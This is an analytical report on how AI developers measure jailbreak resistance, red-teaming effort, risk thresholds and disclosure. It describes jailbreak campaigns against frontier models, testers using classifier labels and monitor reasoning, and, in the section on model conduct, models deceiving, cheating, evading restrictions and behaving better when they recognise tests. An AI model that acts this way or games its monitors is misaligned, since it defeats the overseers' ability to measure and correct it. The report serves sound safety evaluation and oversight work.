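The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from every attempt or only from the prompts that the model answered. Under the searching attack, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0 per cent of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56.1 per cent. If we count every attempt, Fable 5 looks clearly more resistant, with a success rate of 5.0 per cent against 8.5 for Opus 4.8. If we count only the answered prompts, the rates are nearly equal, at 9.7 and 10.1 per cent. The first pair of figures better measures what an attacker can get out of the model. The second suggests that Fable 5's advantage against this attack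 came mostly from declining to reply.

Franco also shows how much results depend on the grader. Five AI models judged every apparent success, and an attempt counted only if at least four of them rated the answer harmful. The share of the same answers rated harmful ranged from 20.0 per cent for one judge to 66.5 per cent for another. The same panel judged all three Anthropic models, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but a rival's figure from another panel could easily be two or three times as high just because the judges were different.

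Franco acknowledges a further weakness in the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was added to the study some months later and tested with a newer attacker model, so part of its higher success rate for attacks may be due to the better attacker. Most of the successful attacks were also outside the areas that Anthropic guards most heavily. Both Fable models almost never complied with requests to develop exploits or ransomware.

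OpenAI's test of the bare GPT-5.6 model accounts for repeated attempts by giving the attacker larger and larger budgets and reporting how often the model resists in the worst case. OpenAI warns that results vary more with a large budget, because the grader must also avoid mistakes on every attempt. If a grader wrongly labels 1 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 39 per cent chance of reporting at least one false success in 50 attempts.

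### Hours of red teaming and the cost of a break

Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which someone finds once and can then use for any request. Rates are a poor measure of this risk, so developers usually report how long testers searched without finding a universal jailbreak, or how long they took to find one.

Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a public jailbreaking competition with the security company Gray Swan. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, but Anthropic had added the same classifier that Fable 5 uses and a similar probe. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak, though they got past the safeguards on two of the simpler tasks. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

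The 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours average one every 36 seconds, so many of them must have been quick tries. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic says both restrictions limit its confidence in the result.

All 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 failed. If 0.15 per cent of such submissions worked, the chance of at least one success in 2,000 would be about 95 per cent. The true success rate for these participants, under these rules, was therefore probably below 0.15 per cent. We can infer little from this about a team with a better method, because its attempts don't come from the same population.

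Two other results in the Fable 5 card show how large that difference can be. Anthropic gave the final launch version of the cyber safeguards to an unnamed partner and to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI's red-teamers developed their own jailbreak that got answers to single requests within a few hours. A developer that published only the partner's result could truthfully report an attack success rate of zero.

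Neither company expects its safeguards to be unbreakable, so the time needed to break them is a better measure of what the companies are trying to achieve. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. OpenAI wants an attacker to need considerable time and effort. Trajectory Labs, one of the testing companies Anthropic hired, had found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite an earlier version of the Fable safeguards, and needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version.

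OpenAI also measures effort in computing time. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That figure can't be converted into hours of human red teaming. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in the same system, often within hours.

A jailbreak may also make the model perform worse, which makes it less useful to an attacker. OpenAI checked for this on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which models reproduce known software flaws. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the best universal jailbreak OpenAI's search had found and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak had almost no effect on performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI had made improvements, though that last figure applies only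 to an attack OpenAI already knew about.

Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would normally be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. An automated attacker completed 57 per cent of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. These figures are fairly easy to interpret because Anthropic used the same attacker and tasks for both models.

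### What counts as universal

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides jailbreaks into three kinds according to what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but unblocks only requests that are probably harmless, or at worst ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a class of such behaviours.

The minor category exists because of Anthropic's safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor, including the one that led to the US export controls. A company with a wide margin will tend to have more minor jailbreaks than one with a narrow margin, even if both block dangerous requests equally well, so a simple count of jailbreaks would make the more cautious company look worse.

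The definitions of a universal jailbreak are similar in spirit, but they set different bars.

| Who | What makes a jailbreak universal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 card | It unblocks most or all cyber tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card | It works on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each |
| OpenAI's private testers, first check | It produces forbidden output on multiple examples |
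| UK AISI, in its tests of GPT-5.5 | It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied |

The last entry describes a finding rather than a formal definition. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak also worked in longer exchanges in which the model used tools. But even when a jailbreak works on "every request", its breadth depends on which requests were tested. A jailbreak that works on all ten requests in a set of similar ones may be narrower than one that works on 80 out of 100 varied requests.

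Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and others on a shared severity scale for jailbreaks. In the early draft that Anthropic published, testers score universality by how many targets, tasks and types of attack a technique works on. This would avoid the argument over what counts as "universal", provided that testers use similar sets of tasks.

For now, the reported result can depend on which definition is used. UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 got answers to single requests in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It might well have passed the first check that OpenAI set for its private testers, which requires forbidden output on multiple examples. At that stage it did not meet Anthropic's definition, which also requires a jailbreak to unblock most of the longer tasks.

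### The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 findings side by side

The headline jailbreak results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 come from different kinds of tests. Participants in a public competition found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in about 1,000 hours, while UK AISI, a government team with privileged access, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. UK AISI's tests of the two models are more comparable, as the table shows.

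| | Public competition, Fable 5 card | UK AISI on Fable 5 | UK AISI on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | GPT-5.6, with fixes between rounds |
| Access | No programming interface, no going back after a block | Open-ended testing, details not given | Exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning, instant classifier labels |
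| Time | About 1,000 hours in total | A few hours, then about two more days | Several rounds; often hours per jailbreak |
| Result | Two jailbreaks, each for one task | Answers to single requests; some steps of longer tasks | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some of them for long tasks |

The testers' access could explain much of the difference in speed. A tester who immediately sees how the classifiers labelled each message, and can read the monitor's reasoning, learns far more from a failed attempt than an ordinary user does. Forlini and Kahn (2026) also judged, in their news report on the findings, *Jailbreaks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, U.K. agency finds*, that this access had probably shortened the work. But the access did not cause the weaknesses, and once testers have found a jailbreak, others may be able to use it without that access.

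Testing effort also differed. UK AISI described its Fable 5 results as interim findings from a short testing period, during which it had to adapt its methods to long tasks with tools. It was still working on changes that might have let its attack complete such tasks, and it warned against using the time it had spent to compare Fable 5 with other models. UK AISI may have been better prepared when it tested GPT-5.6, whose card came out a month later.

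Differences in how the companies define a jailbreak explain less than one might expect. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks let GPT-5.6 complete long tasks in finding flaws and developing exploits, seemingly without reducing its abilities. These come much closer to Anthropic's definition than the jailbreak for single requests did. The companies do differ, however, in what security work they allow. OpenAI lets ordinary users use GPT-5.6 for some of it, such as finding flaws in code when a person leads the search, while Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 blocked a large share of even low-risk work of this kind.

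Fable 5 may really have been harder to break. UK AISI got further with GPT-5.6, and Fable 5's wide safety margin is a plausible reason. I give this some weight, but not much, because the access and timing were so different. The findings do show that skilled testers could quickly get past part of the safeguards on both models. Anthropic's summary that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult" fits the longer tasks much better than single requests.

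The GPT-5.6 findings also concern versions that OpenAI went on to fix. By the launch on 9 July, OpenAI had worked on reproducing and fixing each jailbreak that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, told Forlini and Kahn that such fixes block the specific attacks but not the whole category. UK AISI had earlier jailbroken GPT-5.5 with six hours of work, according to The Decoder, and could not verify OpenAI's final fix because the version it received had a configuration problem.

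### What resistance costs harmless users

Developers can make almost any classifier catch more attacks by lowering its threshold for blocking requests, but it will then block more harmless requests too. At the extreme, a model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak but useless. A resistance figure therefore means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the same system blocks at the same threshold.

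Even a small error rate can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest. It stops 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

OpenAI's biology results show both sides of the trade-off. They measure the models' own behaviour, without the separate monitors.

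| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

The scores of OpenAI's models in the first two columns have fallen steadily since GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 refused 30 per cent of the harmless requests in the test and GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1 per cent. Most users would probably accept a loss of two to four points in safety for that improvement, especially with monitors as a further safeguard. In biology, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage the extra unsafe answers could do.

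The cyber figures are less complete. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The increase could come from blocking more attackers, more legitimate users, or both. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with its figures for how much its monitors catch, including the 80.6 per cent for cybersecurity.

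Anthropic reported that Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of harmless requests through its API and 0.49 per cent on claude.ai. These tests used single questions on sensitive subjects. They didn't measure how often the classifiers interrupt a programmer during a long session, where Anthropic has acknowledged problems. When the classifiers block something, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user may still get an answer, so a test that counts only refusals could miss the block.

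After the export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards, which it expects to block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. Each such change can make the resistance figures in the original card out of date, even though the model's name stays the same.

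### The cards of September 2026

Anthropic changed both its rules and its main claim with Fable 5.1. The model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Some behaviour that would have counted as a bypass of Fable 5 is therefore allowed in Fable 5.1. Anthropic also reports that the new safeguards block much less defensive coding work than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those on Opus 5, its less restricted model.

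The main claim in June was that testers had found no universal jailbreak. In September, it was that Anthropic had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Anthropic's example of such a jailbreak is universal, easy to find, easy to use and available on a very capable model. The September claim is weaker, because a universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not contradict it.

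Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak or complete working exploit, but it reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic found that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of answers its policy allows individually. Whether those ten count as failures depends on whether we judge each answer separately or judge what an attacker could do with the answers combined.

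Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The company had replaced some of the tasks and improved the grading since June, so it retested the older models instead of reusing their published scores. The September results are therefore comparable with one another, but not with the 5 per cent Anthropic reported for Fable 5 in June.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI repeats earlier jailbreaks on new versions to check that its fixes still work. It expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long-running work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When it announced Astra's 91.5 per cent refusal rate, it gave no figure for how often such interruptions would happen.

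## How developers judge and state the risk that remains

Developers cannot tell from a benchmark score or refusal rate alone whether a model is safe enough to release. They also have to make a series of judgments about the results, and two companies with the same results can disagree at any step.

A developer starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm with the model and how. For example, a few people with undergraduate science degrees might use it to try to make a known pathogen. The developer then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which the scenario becomes realistic enough to require special protection. It gathers evidence on whether the model has reached that threshold, adds and tests safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model.

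Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives the final decision on each periodic risk report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, namely that its models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

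A model can pose a high absolute risk but a small marginal risk if a rival already offers the same dangerous help. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even when the marginal risk is small. A developer that reported only the marginal risk could describe the same model as low-risk.

### From suspicion to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows each step in how a developer judges and states the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model can reach a High or Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

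On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent.

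When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it had already concluded that the model met the threshold. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel during expert-led tests and built working exploits for them.

The Critical rating changed the conditions of the release without preventing it. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and planned to give a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first. Outsiders could hardly have predicted this from the framework, because according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities.

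### The thresholds for cyber, AI research and loss of control

The table compares three companies' thresholds. The Google DeepMind column lists the levels the company tested for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, as the Future of Life Institute recorded them.

| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High; Critical | Cyber Autonomy Level 1; Cyber Uplift Level 1 |
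| Faster AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | ML R&D Autonomy Level 1; ML R&D Uplift Level 1 |
| Loss of control | AI with enough access, autonomy and capacity for deceit to make sabotage with catastrophic consequences plausible | No category of its own | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 |

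Google uses "uplift" to mean the help a model gives people and "autonomy" to mean what a model can do alone. Google also sets an alert threshold below each level as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the levels in the table but crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift.

Anthropic tests its models extensively for cyber capabilities and puts its strictest classifiers in front of Fable, but its policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's Mythos therefore has no cyber label to compare with the "Critical" label on OpenAI's Astra, and we can't infer from the labels which model is better at hacking.

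The companies also measure the acceleration of AI research at different points. OpenAI's High level concerns the help that each researcher gets, while Anthropic's second criterion concerns how fast AI improves overall. It takes far more help to double the overall pace than one might think. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a normal year in which computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace means getting two such years into one:

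9² = 81

If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27. Since 27 = 3³, they would have to advance three times as fast as before.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that better algorithms come from both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of researchers' working speed, so they must work nine times as fast to triple that progress. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would at first have required researchers to work about 4 to 9 times as fast, and would now require perhaps 10 times, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

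Those numbers are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a company could reach OpenAI's High level long before Anthropic's threshold. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra's High rating doesn't mean OpenAI has doubled its pace of progress.

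### Help with biological weapons

Biology is the area in which the three frameworks are most alike. "CBRN" in Google's label stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company and level | What triggers it | Latest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons, or "CB-1" | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Opus 5.5 treated as having reached it (September 2026) |
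| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-funded team could use the model in place of a scarce world-class specialist to develop and deploy a new weapon | Mythos 5.2 falls short (November 2026) |
| OpenAI: High | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are High (November 2026) |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human help | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are not rated Critical (November 2026) |
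| Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Significant help for an actor with few resources, enough to raise substantially the ability to cause mass casualties | Gemini 2.5 Pro is below the alert threshold (2025) |

Google has since released several successors to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the last row shows how the company words its conclusions but doesn't describe its current models.

The lower levels all describe roughly the same situation, in which a model helps someone with limited skills or means do what previously took an expert. The higher levels differ more. For example, a model that could run an automated laboratory and produce a known, tightly regulated pathogen from start to finish would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, but not Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

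Testing for the higher levels is also harder, because nobody can ask a model to design a new pathogen and then check whether it works. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has separate tests for High and Critical biological capability, plus exploratory tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the exploratory tests. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, the model develops new methods for problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. A third uses harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capabilities between earlier models and GPT-6.2 Astra, but no distinct jump.

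In November, Anthropic judged from similarly indirect evidence that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. For example, graders estimated that teams using the model would have needed 15 days to get the same results without it. A reader can't tell whether an estimate of 20 days would have crossed the threshold, or whether it would have taken 200. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

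Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a fair reason, since a fixed list of tests from 2024 would be useless now, but it leaves outsiders without a rule to check the decision against. Anthropic also revised its definition of the novel weapons threshold in May 2026, so it judged models released before and after that date by slightly different wording.

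Crossing the higher threshold would also have fewer automatic consequences than its name suggests. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including safeguards that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak reliably, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

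### Absent, not ruled out, or guarded as a precaution

In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI concluded that the models were below Critical in cybersecurity because they had been unable to carry out attacks from start to finish on their own. OpenAI was claiming that the models lacked a capability. In August, it said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, meaning that the evidence no longer showed that the capability was missing. A year earlier, OpenAI had treated a version of GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It applied safeguards as a precaution, which would have been reasonable even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

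Two companies that agree about a model's capabilities can still describe them differently, and the more cautious company can end up with the more alarming label. Suppose both look at the same results and put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 20 per cent. If company A announces a crossing only when one is more likely than not, it will report that the model falls short. If company B wants to be 95 per cent sure that a model falls short before reporting that it does, it will report that it cannot rule the capability out, and will probably switch on the safeguards.

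A claim of absence needs the strongest evidence of the three. If a model fails a task in all of 20 independent attempts, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 per cent, because

(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

An attacker who can retry doesn't need a better rate than that. The calculation also assumes that the testers got the model to perform at its best, which they often don't.

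Labels also tend to leave out the reasons behind them. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology as a precaution and now rates GPT-6.2 Astra High too. A regulator who saw only the two ratings could not tell whether OpenAI had since found firm evidence of the danger.

### A model's own conduct as evidence

The biology thresholds concern what people could do with a model. To judge the risk of losing control of a model, developers also look at whether it cheats on tasks, deceives its users, evades restrictions, or behaves differently when it recognises a test.

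About 50 pages of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card cover alignment and monitorability. OpenAI tested whether Astra respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer, and whether it takes forbidden bait during difficult hacking tasks. It also tested for deception about coding work and about a broken search tool. OpenAI simulated the model's use on its employees' coding work, and looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how testers will judge it instead of about the task. UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research ran their own tests.

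Companies use such results at different points in their judgments. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and its overall rating of that risk depends partly on how the model behaves. It often supports a rating by comparing the model with one it has already rated. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic pointed out that it had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. An error in the rating for Fable 5 would therefore probably carry over to the rating for Opus 5.

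OpenAI has no separate threshold for a model's conduct. According to the 2025 commentary on its framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, probably only when OpenAI uses the model internally at large scale. The same case of deception could therefore raise Anthropic's published risk rating without changing any of OpenAI's.

A model's conduct is harder to compare across developers than its potential for misuse. A single working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but judging conduct requires an estimate of how often the model misbehaves across all the situations it will encounter. Each company bases that estimate on a different sample of situations, some of them from its own internal work.

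A model that recognises tests makes this worse. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *m* of the cases it takes for real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of the tests. The testers will then observe a rate of

*m*(1 − *r*)

Suppose two models behave well whenever they recognise a test. Model A misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases and recognises 90 per cent of tests, so it misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of tests. Model B misbehaves in 2 per cent of real cases and recognises 10 per cent of tests, so it misbehaves in 1.8 per cent of tests. Model A's test result is less than a third of model B's, although model A misbehaves two and a half times as often in real use. Even an outside tester who measures cheating rates on the same tasks for every model cannot remove this error without knowing what share of the tests each model recognises.

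Developers estimate *r* partly by reading the model's written reasoning. But according to InfoQ, OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well overseers can monitor Astra's reasoning. A newer model that shows fewer signs of test awareness may be less aware, or its reasoning may just be harder to read. Anthropic also warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence.

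### How SaferAI scored 12 safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI examined how much these policies commit companies to doing in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

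Low scores are unsurprising when the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described the role of a dedicated risk officer in detail.

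No company scored above 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no stated way to measure them. Many commitments, including those to pause development, were qualified by phrases like "may consider". Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors. If each company aims only to be no worse than the others, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

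Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, so their scores don't measure whether a company follows its framework or how careful it is in practice. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and many scores required subjective judgment. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal by some of the same people. However, they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 individual scores, so others can check them.

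The scores are also out of date for Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That may well be true, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer firm commitments to check.

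Without a stated risk tolerance, the ratings in risk reports are hard to interpret. One reader may take a "low" risk of catastrophe to mean one in a hundred, and another one in a million. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the ratings for two of the company's four threat categories got worse in that report, though neither rose above "low". The two categories were misalignment and non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The weapons rating worsened retroactively after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for revealing alarming facts that it could have withheld, but a rival that disclosed less could easily look safer.

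### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has checked one of these judgments in unusual detail. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and said that people have difficulty judging how much AI speeds them up.

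Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less definite in the version it showed METR. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

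METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But the evaluators found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's sentence about the acceleration was literally accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but "roughly 2" would have been just as accurate and would have told readers that the company was at its threshold.

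METR's own estimate was imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. That range is too wide to establish whether the true value is above or below 2.

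People who read the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic's public position moved from "not yet" to "met" within three months, partly because of which half of that definition it applied.

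### What Anthropic removed and why

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion for themselves because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

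Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Removing it partly serves an ordinary commercial interest, but there is also a safety argument for doing so. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing the methods that sped it up could make that worse. Anthropic's policy also allows redactions to comply with the law, protect privacy and withhold information that someone could use to cause harm. The company has to disclose each redaction in its risk reports and aims to give a brief reason.

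The objection is that outsiders must rely on METR's judgment about the most important part, and METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access might have weighed it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full version.

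A report without redactions is not necessarily more open. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing from the review, although the company had the right to veto publication. But the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. The November team saw computing budgets, staffing figures and performance data on unreleased models, so it had far more information that Anthropic might want to keep secret.

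Anthropic's policy has a stricter rule for risk reports on models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and must comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic's leaders and oversight bodies decide whether a report is redacted heavily enough for the rule to apply.

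## Scoring how much developers disclose

Few readers have time to check every company's system cards, frameworks and risk reports for missing information. Several research groups do this and publish disclosure indexes, which score each developer on how much it has made public.

### How an index turns documents into a score

To build an index, researchers list the items they want developers to disclose, such as the size of the training data or the results of jailbreak tests. They then set a rule for giving credit and decide how much each item counts. If a developer earns credit *c* (from 0 to 1) on each of *n* items, and the weights *w* add up to 100, its total is

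*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

The rule for awarding points can alone determine which developer scores higher. Suppose developer A mentions ten topics in one vague sentence each, while developer B covers five of them thoroughly and ignores the rest. A scores 10 and B scores 5 if any mention earns a point, but A's score drops to 0 and B's stays at 5 if only a thorough account does.

Weights can have the same effect. Suppose developer C discloses 90 per cent of the technical items on a list and 40 per cent of the safety items, while developer D discloses 50 per cent of the technical items and 70 per cent of the safety items.

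| Weight of technical and safety items | C's total | D's total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 65 | 60 |
| 25 and 75 | 52.5 | 65 |

C leads as long as safety counts for less than 4/7 (about 57 per cent) of the total. Above that, D leads, even though neither developer has disclosed anything more. Giving every item the same weight doesn't avoid the problem, because a topic that the researchers split into ten items counts ten times as much as a topic they leave as one.

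### One company, three verdicts

xAI is a good example of how much these choices matter. It came joint last in one recent index and got a failing grade in another, but was among the top companies in a third.

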